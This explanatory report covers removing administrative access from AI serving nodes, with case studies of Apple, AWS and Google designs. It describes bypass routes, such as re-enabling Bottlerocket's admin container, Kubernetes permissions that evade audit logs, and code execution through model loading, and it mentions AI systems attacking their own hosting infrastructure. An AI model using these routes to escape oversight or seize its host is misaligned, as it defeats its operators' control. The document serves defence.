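# Removing Administrative Access from Servers That Run AI Models

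## How AI models are served and who can reach the servers

Companies that offer AI models over the internet run them on servers in data centres. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. To answer requests, a company loads the weights onto servers called serving nodes, which usually contain several accelerators (specialised chips, most often graphics processors or GPUs, that do the arithmetic). Some staff can normally log in to these nodes and run any command, so that they can repair them when they break. Removing administrative access would take this ability away from everyone, and the company would have to run and repair its nodes by other means.

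When responses from a group of nodes slow to a crawl and automatic restarts do not help, the engineer on duty may open a remote shell, a text session in which the server runs whatever commands she types. She reads the error messages, finds the hung process and restarts it. With the same privileges, she could also read the model's weights from the node's disk or memory and start sending them elsewhere, or look at what users are asking. A thief who had obtained her credentials could do the same. Can the company manage without such sessions, how much safer would it be without them, and how could a customer or regulator check that nobody can log in any more?

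Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that Apple built without remote shells. Apple considers it exceptionally hard to place enforceable limits on an emergency access session while someone is using it, even when the access controls are well designed. An administrator who backs up a live server during an outage may accidentally copy users' data, and ransomware gangs pursue administrators' credentials to get this kind of access. Apple is promoting its alternative, but its account of ordinary practice fits the reference architecture in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which Guo and Tomlinson (2026) drafted for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That architecture includes interactive shells among the standard services of a large computing facility.

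### The path of a request

The user's application sends the prompt over an encrypted connection to the company's public interface, or gateway. *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025) describes a small open version of this arrangement. Its gateway checks the application's key, looks up which nodes are running the requested model and forwards the prompt to one of them, and the answer comes back by the same route. Larger gateways also balance load, count usage, limit request rates and filter harmful or sensitive content, according to Guo and Tomlinson, who note that operators often have to log requests and responses for security and audit.

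A gateway that filters prompts has to read them, so the encrypted connection usually ends at the gateway or just before it. User data is therefore in plain text at the edge of the system, and perhaps in its logs, before it reaches any model. Apple gives the example of a load balancer that logs thousands of requests wholesale during a troubleshooting session.

A router then picks the node. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes Alibaba's production system, in which a component named the Master receives the prompt's length and some cache keys, then chooses a worker based on load and how much earlier computation the worker can reuse. In this design, choosing a node does not require the text of the prompt, though running the model does.

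On the node, a program called the inference engine runs the model on incoming prompts. It handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces its answer one token at a time. For each token so far, it stores a "key" vector and a "value" vector per layer of the model in the KV cache. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains that without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole sequence at each step. The cache must be in the accelerator's own fast memory during the computation. Because the engine serves many requests at once, that memory holds the caches of many users.

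That memory is scarce, so serving systems also keep copies of the cache elsewhere. *RTP-LLM* spreads the cache over GPU memory, the worker's local memory, a remote cache and a separate file store. A cache can also outlast the computation that made it. According to *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026), when an AI agent pauses to run an outside tool, the engine may hold the agent's cache in accelerator memory while it waits. The engine computes the cached vectors from the user's words, so a copy of them has to count as user data.

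The engine runs on an operating system, whose administrator can ordinarily read the files and memory of every process on the node. If the company rents its nodes from a cloud provider, the operating system often runs on a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), a company that controls its own hardware and software can read, in plain text, all the data its models process; if it rents a virtual machine, the cloud provider can examine that machine's memory as well. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, likewise says in its *Security Model* that the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory unless the service uses confidential computing (processor features that encrypt a workload's memory and isolate it from the machine's operator).

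The control plane is the set of systems that decide which software runs on which node and can start, stop or replace that software. Kubernetes and Slurm are common examples. Prompts do not normally pass through the control plane, but someone who controls it can make a node run an altered engine, which can read everything the original could.

A model's weights pass from storage over the network into a node's ordinary memory, then into accelerator memory, where they stay for as long as the node serves the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection for weights. The first includes best-effort encryption in storage, and the second adds encryption in transit. Confidential computing, which protects the weights while the accelerators are using them, appears only at the fourth, so a company can meet the first three levels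 with its weights unencrypted in memory. A very large model may span several nodes, each holding only a share of the weights, which limits what an administrator can reach in one session. But each node needs some means of fetching its share from storage, and an administrator on the node may be able to use the same means to fetch the rest.

### Who has power over each layer

Serving companies divide the work in various ways, but these roles are common. Site engineers keep the service running, and release engineers deploy new software to the nodes.

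| Layer | What lies there unencrypted | People and programs with power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Prompts and responses, often in logs too | Site engineers; filtering and logging services |
| Inference engine | Weights, prompts, responses, KV caches | Researchers and engineers who write it; release engineers who ship it |
| Operating system | Whatever the engine holds in memory or on disk | Site engineers with administrative access; monitoring software |
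| Hypervisor | The memory of each virtual machine | Cloud provider's staff and its automated services |
| Control plane | Usually neither, though it can start software that reads both | Site and release engineers; schedulers and deployment tools |
| Accelerator memory | Weights and KV caches | Whoever controls the software beneath the engine; technicians at the machine |

The table includes researchers because they need to work with the model, which has often meant access to the weights. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, want to limit the number of people at Google DeepMind and similar developers who can reach the weights unilaterally. They suggest building interfaces that let people do ordinary machine-learning work, then hardening those interfaces. Experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how far the number has to fall. Some insisted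 that weights cannot be secure unless it drops to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

Data-centre technicians may have no account on a server but still have physical access to it. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists damage to network equipment, theft of intellectual property and sabotage among the risks from a malicious person with such access. Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the board that lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it works independently of the operating system and can control how the machine boots, so whoever controls it effectively controls most of the software running on the machine.

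Automated services also hold privileges, and some of these services now contain AI models. Guo and Tomlinson class autonomous agents as insiders. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a panel of industry and government specialists ranked threat modelling of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective things the field could do. Several contributors to that paper disclose that they sell AI security services, and the ranking does not measure how likely such an attack is.

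An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including employees of the developer, the cloud provider or a supplier. An outside attacker must steal access or exploit a flaw. The engineer's shell access matters in both cases, because the server gives an outsider with her credentials the same access it gives her.

A company can limit what either kind of person achieves by reducing the system's attack surface and applying the principle of least privilege. The attack surface is all the points where somebody could try to get in or take something out, including every network service, login route, piece of third-party code and person with access. Under least privilege, each person and program gets only the access needed for its task. An engineer who is given the power to read everything on a node so that she can restart one process has more access than the principle allows. In practice, the company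 grants it because nobody can foresee which command the next outage will need.

### What can go wrong

Four harms are at stake, and they do not all pull in the same direction.

Theft of the weights is the hardest to reverse. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also escapes any restrictions and monitoring the developer had placed on the model's use. Exposing user data requires much less copying, since a few lines from a log may be enough to do damage.

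Tampering covers changes to the model and to the safeguards around it. Someone with sufficient privileges could switch off the gateway's filters or replace the weights with an altered set that behaves normally for most users. Tampering can also happen by accident. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a human give final approval before any model goes into production, because weak controls can let an incorrect or unapproved model through.

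Loss of service is another harm. Outsiders can cause it by sending requests that demand extraordinary amounts of computation, but much of it happens without an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson write that at the scale of the newest AI data centres, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Administrators can use their access to restore service, but that access also makes theft, exposure and tampering easier. A company that removes it has to find another way to deal with outages.

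### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the vocabulary used to discuss these threats comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at a model's weights, in nine categories. They range from familiar ones, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords, to bribery, a compromised supplier, an implanted device and a military takeover of the site. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed to stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions.

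| Level | Attackers it should thwart | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and real access |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
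| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades |

RAND's framework first addresses insider threats at SL3, so a company can meet SL2 without planning for a dishonest employee, even though RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks to an SL2 system. Least privilege is already an SL1 measure. The main theme of SL3 is "aggressively" reducing the attack surface, and RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that, against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". SL3 also lets authorised users interact with the weights only through software that reduces the risk of copying, which an unrestricted shell on a serving node hardly does.

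RAND based the levels on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about defending against stronger attackers. They broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against all attackers, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach.

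The terms have nevertheless remained in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale from model weights to the techniques behind them, covering 44 attack vectors. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first detailed standard that targets RAND's highest level. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on an SL3 standard and an SL5 overlay for data centres.

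RAND's security levels cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not the integrity or availability of the model, so a company's claim to meet SL3 does not establish that users' prompts are safe. RAND also warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness in another, which is relevant to any proposal to close a single route. During an outage, the SL5 benchmark puts security ahead of availability and bars staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault in production.

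## What interactive administrative access is, and what removing it means

Interactive administrative access is the ability of a person or program to run privileged commands of its choosing on a running server. The definition covers more than remote logins because a company can disable those and still leave people with this ability by other routes.

Interactive administrative access has three parts. First, the caller chooses the commands rather than picking from a fixed list. Second, the commands run with privilege, which on a serving node should mean enough power to reach the weights or other people's prompts, or to change the software that handles them. An account can have that power without being the administrator ("root" on Linux). For example, the account that runs the inference engine can normally read the weights, because the engine has to. Third, the system is live, with real weights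 in memory and real users sending requests, so a shell on a test machine with a dummy model does not count.

### The forms it takes

The remote shell, usually opened with SSH, is the most familiar form of interactive access and probably the easiest to remove. But many companies run the inference engine inside a container, a package that holds a program and its files and keeps them apart from the rest of the machine. Kubernetes, the control-plane software mentioned above, has an "exec" command that starts a new process in a running container, and that process can be a shell if the container includes one.

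Security-minded engineers therefore often leave the shell out of the container. *KEP-277* (2019) describes a Kubernetes feature that gets around this. An engineer names a running pod and a second container image full of debugging tools. The control plane checks that she has permission, the node fetches the image and starts it inside the pod, and she attaches to its console. This debugging sidecar works whatever the original container holds, and a default installation of Kubernetes allows it. In one of the document's examples, an engineer attaches a debugger to a live process, copies a small set of shell tools into that process's container, and opens a shell there. This requires two powerful Linux privileges, which the engineer can request for the sidecar unless the cluster's administrators have set a policy against it. On a serving node, the same debugger could read weights and prompts from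 the engine's memory.

The tool that starts sidecars can also start a privileged container in the node's own namespace, as Kubernetes' *KEP-1441* explains, which gives much the same result as logging in to the node. Some permissions let their holders run commands even though they don't appear to. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone allowed to run privileged pods can use them to take over the node. Permission to "get" the nodes/proxy resource, which sounds read-only, lets its holder run commands in every pod on the node, and those commands bypass the audit log.

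Cloud providers offer session managers, which open a shell through the provider's own service instead of SSH, so a server without SSH can still allow shell access. One example is Bottlerocket, an operating system that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for running containers. AWS says its images include neither an SSH server nor a shell, but by default they start a "control container" with an agent through which an authorised user can run commands or open a shell session. From there, the user can enter a more powerful "admin container". According to Bottlerocket's developers, this second container has an SSH server and also accepts logins over the serial console, a text connection to the machine that does not depend on its network. Hypervisors offer a similar console for virtual machines, and management controllers often do for physical ones. On Google's App Engine hosting service, one click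 on the SSH button puts the machine into debug mode and opens a session, according to Google Cloud's *Debugging an instance*.

Notebooks also give interactive access, although few people would call them administrative tools. A notebook is a web page in which a researcher types code and runs it piece by piece in a program that stays in memory. If that program has loaded a model's weights, one more line of code can write them to another location. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues for RAND's highest security level prohibits interactive coding environments inside the isolated network zones that hold the most sensitive weights. Code must pass tests and be signed before it enters those zones. Researchers, and AI models that write and run their own experiments, can experiment more freely outside them.

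### What falls outside the definition

Operators still need to find out what is wrong with a machine. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service has a mode in which customers cannot log in to the nodes, and AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane* lists what they can do instead. An operator can have a node collect its system logs and upload them to storage, or read the messages that the node periodically writes to a console. She picks the node and the command but cannot change what the command does. Fixed management commands like these fall outside the definition of interactive administrative access, no matter how much privilege they run with.

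Automated deployment is harder to classify. Someone chooses the software it installs, and that software may run with full privileges. It differs from interactive access because the release pipeline puts tests and other people's approvals between that choice and the live machine. If one engineer can push an unreviewed container to a serving node in two minutes, she has something like shell access with a two-minute delay.

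Metrics and logs accept no commands, but they can carry the same data out of a server that a shell would expose. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations*, a guide to its Triton inference server, recommends turning off metrics and request tracing unless the operator needs them, because they may capture sensitive information. Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute and left out general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave a node.

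### Removal, time limits, second approvals and recordings

Companies sometimes describe four measures as if they were one: removing administrative access, granting it for a limited time, requiring a second person's approval, and recording what happens. Only removal takes the ability away, since the other three still allow access under certain conditions.

With time-limited access, nobody has administrative privileges by default. An engineer requests them, usually giving a reason, and the system issues a credential that expires after perhaps an hour. Fewer people hold privileges at any moment, and a password stolen while its owner has none doesn't give the thief administrative access by itself. Until the credential expires, however, the engineer can do whatever a permanent administrator can, including copying the model's weights. Copying a one-terabyte set takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second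 connection.

When access expires, the session also has to end, and revoking the credential may not end it. A shell in a Kubernetes debugging sidecar keeps running after the user's connection drops, and Kubernetes provides no command for stopping it from outside. An engineer can also leave behind changes such as a new account or a scheduled job. Replacing the machine removes all of these. When a user turns off debug mode on Google Cloud's App Engine, for example, the service stops the virtual machine and restarts the application on a clean one.

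Dual authorization requires a second authorized person to approve a sensitive action. Its protection depends on whether that person approves individual commands, which they can at least read first, or a whole session, whose commands they cannot know in advance.

Recording means keeping a copy of what the engineer typed and what the server returned. The copy has to go to a machine she does not control, since an administrator can usually edit the logs on the server itself. Kubernetes does not let anyone delete a debugging sidecar from the pod's description, but that entry shows only that somebody added a container and which image it used, not what they typed in it. Recordings help investigators and probably deter employees who expect to be identified. They do much less against a foreign thief using an employee's credentials, and they cannot undo the theft of weights.

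Apple objects to emergency shells because limits on them are hard to enforce during use. The same objection applies to all three of the weaker measures, which control the start of a session and preserve evidence of it but don't limit what an administrator can do during it.

### A ladder of arrangements

These measures form a rough scale of administrative access, from a permanent root login to a server image with no login function.

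| Arrangement | What one person can do alone | How fast | What record is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing root login | Anything, on every node the account reaches | Seconds | Logs on the node, which she can alter |
| Login on request, time-limited and recorded | Anything, until the grant expires | Minutes | Her request and, if stored elsewhere, the recording |
| The same, with a second person's approval | Nothing before approval; afterwards anything, unless the colleague is watching | As long as the colleague takes | Both names and the recording |
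| Login function present but switched off | Anything, if she can switch it on again | Minutes | A changed setting |
| No login function in the image | Nothing by logging in; anything, if she can deploy other software alone | Minutes to days, depending on the release pipeline | A deployment record |

The rungs are ordered by how much of the login function remains, which doesn't exactly match how safe they are. Against a single dishonest employee, a working login that needs a colleague's approval may well be safer than a disabled login that she can enable herself. Protection also varies widely within the last rung, because an image without a shell does little to stop the engineer who used to log in if she can quickly replace it with one that has a shell.

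### Hard cases

Suppose that an engine crashes and the operating system writes the contents of its memory to a file, which an engineer sends to the vendor's support staff. Nobody chose any commands, so this is not interactive access. But the file may contain weights, prompts and cryptographic keys, and it is now on another company's computers. Similarly, AWS says an operator can use a fixed command in Amazon's managed service to capture a node's network traffic. This is not interactive access either, but if the gateway forwards prompts to that node unencrypted, the capture contains them. A company that removes shells therefore still has to examine the output of every fixed command that remains.

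A profiler measures where a program spends its time, and one that returns function names and durations counts as a metric. Some diagnostic tools, however, return the contents of any memory address the caller requests. The caller cannot change anything with such a tool, but she can read the engine's entire memory by requesting one address after another. This meets the definition of interactive administrative access, even though the tool has only one function, because each address amounts to a command of the caller's choosing.

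Interfaces for loading models are a less obvious way to run programs on a server, because a model sounds like data. NVIDIA warns that some components of its Triton server execute code from the store of model files, with the server process's file access, credentials and network access, and that Triton provides no sandbox to confine that code. Anyone who can add a model to a live server can therefore run a program on it, so by default Triton loads its models at startup and refuses changes afterwards. NVIDIA suggests running the server under a non-root account, which protects the rest of the machine but not the weights, since the process must be able to read them.

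The security firm Kroll demonstrated the problem on TorchServe, another inference server. Its testers changed a model's accompanying Python file to read the machine's list of user accounts, then registered the model through the management interface. When they sent the model a request, the list appeared in the server's log. They also hid a command in the file that stores the weights, which uses a Python format that can carry instructions, and the server ran that too. Kroll hesitated to call either result a vulnerability, because the software was working as designed and, in its view, loading an outside model amounts to running an unknown program. TorchServe's developers responded by requiring a credential and restricting the sources of models by default. Fewer people have access after those changes, but those who do still have interactive administrative access. A flaw in an inference engine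 is a different problem, because it gives a stranger powers that nobody meant to grant.

A signature on an image also does not show that administrative access has been removed. Google's Confidential Space runs a program on sensitive data inside a virtual machine whose operator is not supposed to see that data. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* lists two official versions of the operating system, and the operator picks one when she deploys the program. The production version locks her out, while the debug version gives her SSH and root access. Google intends the debug version for non-production data, but the data's owner has to enforce this. She can do so with a policy that releases data only to a machine that proves it is running a supported production image.

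*Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), which NCC Group produced for Google, examined what happens if the owner writes that policy carelessly. It found no major vulnerabilities, but a policy lacking one check could let the program run on the debug image, where an attacker with SSH could steal the token that unlocks the data. The assessment listed no existing control against this and recommended better guidance for policy writers. Tinfoil, which hosts software in similarly protected machines, addresses this risk on the user's side. Its debug machines accept SSH but cannot pass the proof, and its client software refuses to connect to them.

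A server running a debug image that can obtain neither model weights nor real requests is a test machine, and its shell is harmless. If the image can fetch the weights, an administrator can regain her old access by installing it. To prevent weight theft, the system that releases the weights or their decryption keys has to refuse requests from debug images, because a client that refuses to send prompts to those images protects only the prompts.

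The last case is a login function that someone has switched off. On Bottlerocket, an administrator can disable both the control container and the admin container, which closes the usual ways in. Bottlerocket's documentation explains how to get back in. The administrator deploys a small pod, attaches the node's settings program and the file through which that program communicates with the operating system, and gives the pod the security label that allows access to that file. She then opens a shell in the pod, changes one setting to turn the admin container back on, and deletes the pod. Almost any container image with a shell will work.

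One way to disable the function more thoroughly is to tell Bottlerocket to fetch the admin container from an address that does not exist, so that it cannot start. A user suggests this in *Admin Container available by default, but doc says disabled*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, but acknowledges that anyone who can reach the control container can change the address back. A cluster-wide rule against pods that attach the node's own files would block the pod route. But Kubernetes warns that someone with permission to edit the labels on a namespace, the subdivision of a cluster to which such rules apply, may be able to loosen the rules.

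### A test for removal

These cases suggest counting access as removed only if no one who used to hold it can restore it alone. If an engineer can get a shell back only through a change that the system requires a colleague to approve, she has lost access as an individual, though the two of them could still restore it together.

To apply the test, a company lists everyone who could run commands on its serving nodes before the change, including automated accounts, and checks whether any of their remaining permissions could be used to regain that ability. These permissions are seldom called access. They include the rights to change a node's settings, create pods, edit the policy that restricts pods, load a model, choose or sign an image, and decide which images may receive the weights. Anyone who can change other people's permissions effectively holds all of these permissions.

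Amazon's managed mode has no SSH service or session agent, and AWS says that even the owner of the customer's account cannot lift its restrictions on the underlying machines. But customers can still attach debugging sidecars and run their own pod that offers SSH. AWS points out that such a session stays within the pod, which protects the operating system, but the engine's memory may be in the same pod. To pass the test, a customer also has to restrict its Kubernetes permissions.

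Under the stricter rule Apple set for its Private Cloud Compute nodes, nobody may expand privileged access while a node is running, for example by loading more software. Each node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and the list of approved code cannot change while the node is running. If the design works as Apple describes, an administrator cannot add a shell to a running node. She would need a new signed release, and whether she could get one alone depends on Apple's release process.

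## How servers are run, and repaired, without anyone logging in

A company that closes every login route to its serving nodes still has to install software on them, detect faults and restore service. It can do this by deciding in advance which programs a node may run and what information may leave it, and by replacing faulty nodes instead of repairing them by hand.

### From source code to a replaced node

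The engineers start by working out what a node needs to serve the model, which is an operating system kernel, drivers for the accelerators, the inference engine, and a small agent that reports the node's condition and accepts a few fixed commands. An ordinary Linux server also comes with a shell, usually an SSH service and a package manager, and often compilers and a debugger. The engineers leave these out because each one lets someone run unreviewed programs. Python is harder to leave out because many inference engines use it. Its interpreter will run any script it can open, so a node without a shell may still have a way to run unreviewed programs.

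A build system then compiles the reviewed source code into one image and computes the image's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. It signs the hash with a private key. The company has to guard that key, because anyone who can use it can put the shell back.

In secure boot, a small program fixed in the node's hardware checks the signature on the next program to load, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and the engine. If a check fails, the node does not start. Google (2024) describes using measured boot on its production machines. In measured boot, the hardware records the hash of each program as it loads, and another system can use the record to decide whether to trust the machine. Measuring alone does not stop altered software from starting, so a company that relies on it also has to withhold weights and requests from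 any node whose record looks wrong.

An attacker might add a program after startup, so the node also keeps its system files read-only and runs only programs whose hashes appear on a signed list.

Logs need similar treatment. Most software writes them as free text, which can include users' words. If an engine fails to parse a request, for instance, its error message may quote the part it could not parse. On a locked node, engineers define every log record beforehand as a set of fields, and only those fields leave the node. The fields are the time, the node's number, an error code from a fixed list, the length of the request in tokens, and the temperature of an accelerator.

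When an engine hangs, the control plane can restore service without anyone logging in or first finding the cause. It detects that the node has stopped responding to its health check, a small test request sent every few seconds. It then stops routing prompts to the node and has the agent restart the engine. If that fails, it reboots the node from the signed image, which clears most faults that exist only in memory. If the reboot also fails, it takes the node out of service, moves the work to a spare and alerts a technician to replace the faulty part.

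Automatic repair can itself cause an outage if a faulty health check marks healthy nodes as broken. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk about the Google project of that name, recommends a separate safety check that critical systems consult before they change anything. The check can block an attempt to reboot a large part of the fleet at once, or to stop a service that is still receiving user traffic.

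If the fault is in the software, however, every replacement node has it too. Engineers have to fix the code, get it reviewed, build and sign a new image, and test it on a few nodes before installing it on the rest. Most objections to removing administrative access concern this slower process.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to answer requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. It set five requirements for the system:

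1. A node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even for debugging.
2. Technical mechanisms enforce the guarantees, which must not depend on outside components such as a load balancer.
3. Nodes have no privileged interface through which Apple's staff could get round the protections, even in a severe outage.
4. An attacker cannot go after a particular user's data without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system.
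5. Outside researchers can verify the guarantees, and can check that the software they inspected is the software in production.

The ban on privileged interfaces removes administrative access, but it would do little by itself to protect prompts. In an ordinary service the gateway decrypts prompts, so staff could read them there even if they could not log in to the nodes. With Private Cloud Compute, the user's device encrypts each request to the keys of particular nodes, so the load balancers and gateways along the way cannot decrypt it.

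The device picks those nodes from a small subset that the load balancer offers. Requests carry no identifying information and reach the load balancer through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. A single compromised node could therefore decrypt only a small share of requests, and an attacker could not easily steer a particular person's requests to it.

Each node is a server that Apple built around its own chips. It runs a cut-down operating system derived from iOS and macOS. Apple left out remote shells, interactive debugging, the usual tools for observing a running system, and the "Developer Mode" that its other products offer. It also prevents nodes from compiling new code while they run. This is demanding because much accelerator software does that, and Apple wrote a new machine-learning stack for these nodes.

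The node's code signing would have stopped anyone from loading extra programs through a shell. Apple left the shell out anyway, reasoning that open-ended access gives an attacker a broad attack surface. This seems right, because someone limited to the programs already on a machine can still combine them in ways their developers did not expect.

Apple wrote components that give its site engineers a small, fixed set of operational metrics, instead of using general monitoring tools. Several independent layers of review check which logs and metrics may leave a node. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024) lists splunkloggingd, the program that filters outgoing logs, among the components whose source code the company published. The news site 9to5Mac also lists components named CloudMetrics and CloudRemoteDiagnostics. The second name suggests that Apple kept some way of diagnosing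 nodes remotely, which would be compatible with its rules if the diagnostics are fixed commands.

Apple's deletion rules also make it safer to reboot or replace a node. The engine deletes a request's data after answering, and the node periodically recycles the memory areas that handle user data in case any remains. Every reboot gives the data volume new random encryption keys. The node does not store the old keys, so nobody can read data written before the reboot, not even a technician who removes the drive.

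Apple's five requirements all concern users' data, and none mentions theft of its models. The same measures make it harder to copy weights from a node, but a company that worries mainly about weights would also have to restrict who can read them in storage, before they reach a node.

### The move to Google's data centres

*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) announced that some of Apple's new models would run on Google Cloud. Apple had built these models with Google, using the technology behind Google's Gemini family. The most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tasks that use outside tools, needed NVIDIA GPUs. Apple kept the same five requirements.

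Apple designed the original chips, servers and operating system and put them in its own data centres. On Google Cloud, its software runs in virtual machines on Google's computers, which have Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. Somebody might now also have administrative access through Google's host software, which runs underneath those virtual machines.

Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone, because a person with privileged access to the host might still learn something indirectly, for example from the timing of operations. It therefore prohibits privileged access at every level, from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) describe the host software as open source and jointly engineered by Apple and Google.

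Inside the node, Apple also keeps the keys that decrypt requests in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. A dedicated process reads incoming network data first, so that a malicious request does not reach the engine directly. Where a compromised component could leak user data, chips from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. It retains control of the Private Cloud Compute software, and its devices trust only software Apple has approved.

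The system did not have all of these protections at launch. Apple said in June that it would phase in the complete set during a preview over the summer.

### Amazon's Nitro hosts

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs customers' virtual machines on hosts built around Nitro, its own combination of hardware cards and a very small hypervisor. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Even the most privileged employees can do maintenance only through a limited set of logged administrative commands, none of which gives them customer data.

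The hypervisor has no shell or interactive mode, and AWS also omitted networking software, an SSH server and general-purpose file systems. It mainly carries out commands such as starting and stopping virtual machines. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that Nitro components never open an outbound connection in normal operation. One hardened service listens for commands, checks their parameters and returns the results. An intruder trying to send data out from a Nitro component would have to make it do something it otherwise never does, which should be easier to detect than one more connection among many.

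This arrangement locks out AWS but not its customers. An AI company that rents Nitro machines can still give its own engineers SSH access to the virtual machines where its model runs. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that customers with highly sensitive data build a special system image to keep their own staff out. A cloud provider's promise of "no operator access" therefore does not cover the engineers of the company that runs the model.

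AWS operates more of the system for Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (2025), which describes Bedrock's inference engine, says that AWS staff cannot sign in to the underlying machines or see prompts and responses, and that they administer the service through automation and secure interfaces. According to AWS presentation slides (2026), the general Nitro claim also covers AI accelerators, and the restrictions appear in AWS's service terms. These are AWS's descriptions of its own systems. A contract gives customers a remedy if the descriptions are false, but it does not help them find out whether they are.

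### Google's Zero Touch Prod

Google started with a very large existing system in which many people had privileged access, and restricted that access in stages. Under its Zero Touch Prod rule, as stated in a 2020 Google book on secure systems, every change in production must be made by automation, validated by software, or made through an audited emergency mechanism.

Engineers do much of the work through "safe proxies". To stop a job on Borg, Google's control plane, an engineer types the command on her workstation with a prefix that sends it to the proxy. The proxy logs the request and checks that she belongs to a group allowed to make it. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits until someone from a second group approves. It then runs the command and returns the output. The servers refuse administrative commands that come from anywhere else, except in emergencies. The proxy can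 also limit how fast changes take effect, so a mistyped command might restart a few machines instead of thousands.

According to Google, most of its staff had no shell access to production machines by June 2024. Teams that had used SSH for a few predictable tasks now use interfaces that each have a small number of fixed functions. Teams that cannot predict which commands they will need send each one through a proxy for a colleague to approve. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure still open full shells with a second person's approval. An engineer may open a shell alone only when Google has locked itself out of its own systems. Google keeps the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session.

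Under the test set out above, administrative access has been removed only if no one who used to have it can restore it alone. Most of Google's engineers cannot do so, but anyone who can reach the lockout keys can. Google has therefore not removed administrative access in the strict sense, although it has made access by one person acting alone very rare and easy to notice.

### General-purpose systems without a shell

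A company without Apple's or Google's resources can start from an existing operating system. Bottlerocket leaves the shell out of its main image but supplies containers through which an administrator can get one. Talos Linux, which Sidero Labs develops to run Kubernetes, has no shell and no SSH service. Administrators manage it through a programming interface that accepts commands such as restarting a service, reading logs or upgrading the system.

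Talos's interface can also copy files off a node, so an administrator with full permissions may not need a shell to take weights from the node's disk. The Kubernetes routes described earlier, such as privileged pods, also remain available. Systems like these remove the easiest ways to log in, but the customer must close the other routes.

### Which of these designs serve frontier models

| Design | Who can no longer log in | Shell kept for emergencies | Models |
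|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple's staff; on Google Cloud, the host's staff too, once the protections are complete | No | Apple's, including those built with Gemini technology |
| Nitro hosts | AWS's staff | No, according to AWS | Whatever the customer runs |
| Mantle | AWS's staff | No, according to AWS | All models on Bedrock |
| Zero Touch Prod | Most Google staff, unless a colleague approves | Yes | Google's production services in general |
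| Bottlerocket | Nobody until the customer disables the extra containers | Yes, by default | Whatever the customer runs |
| Talos | Anyone who relied on SSH or a console shell | No | Whatever the customer runs |

Mantle is the clearest example of a frontier model running on nodes without operator logins. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says that all Bedrock models run on Mantle and benefit from its design. These include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to LiteLLM's developer documentation, *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*. Google also offers Private AI Compute, which TechInformed describes as a sealed cloud environment for Gemini models with an outside audit of its initial design. Google's wider controls presumably cover its other Gemini servers, but Google warns that individual services may need more time to adopt the latest controls.

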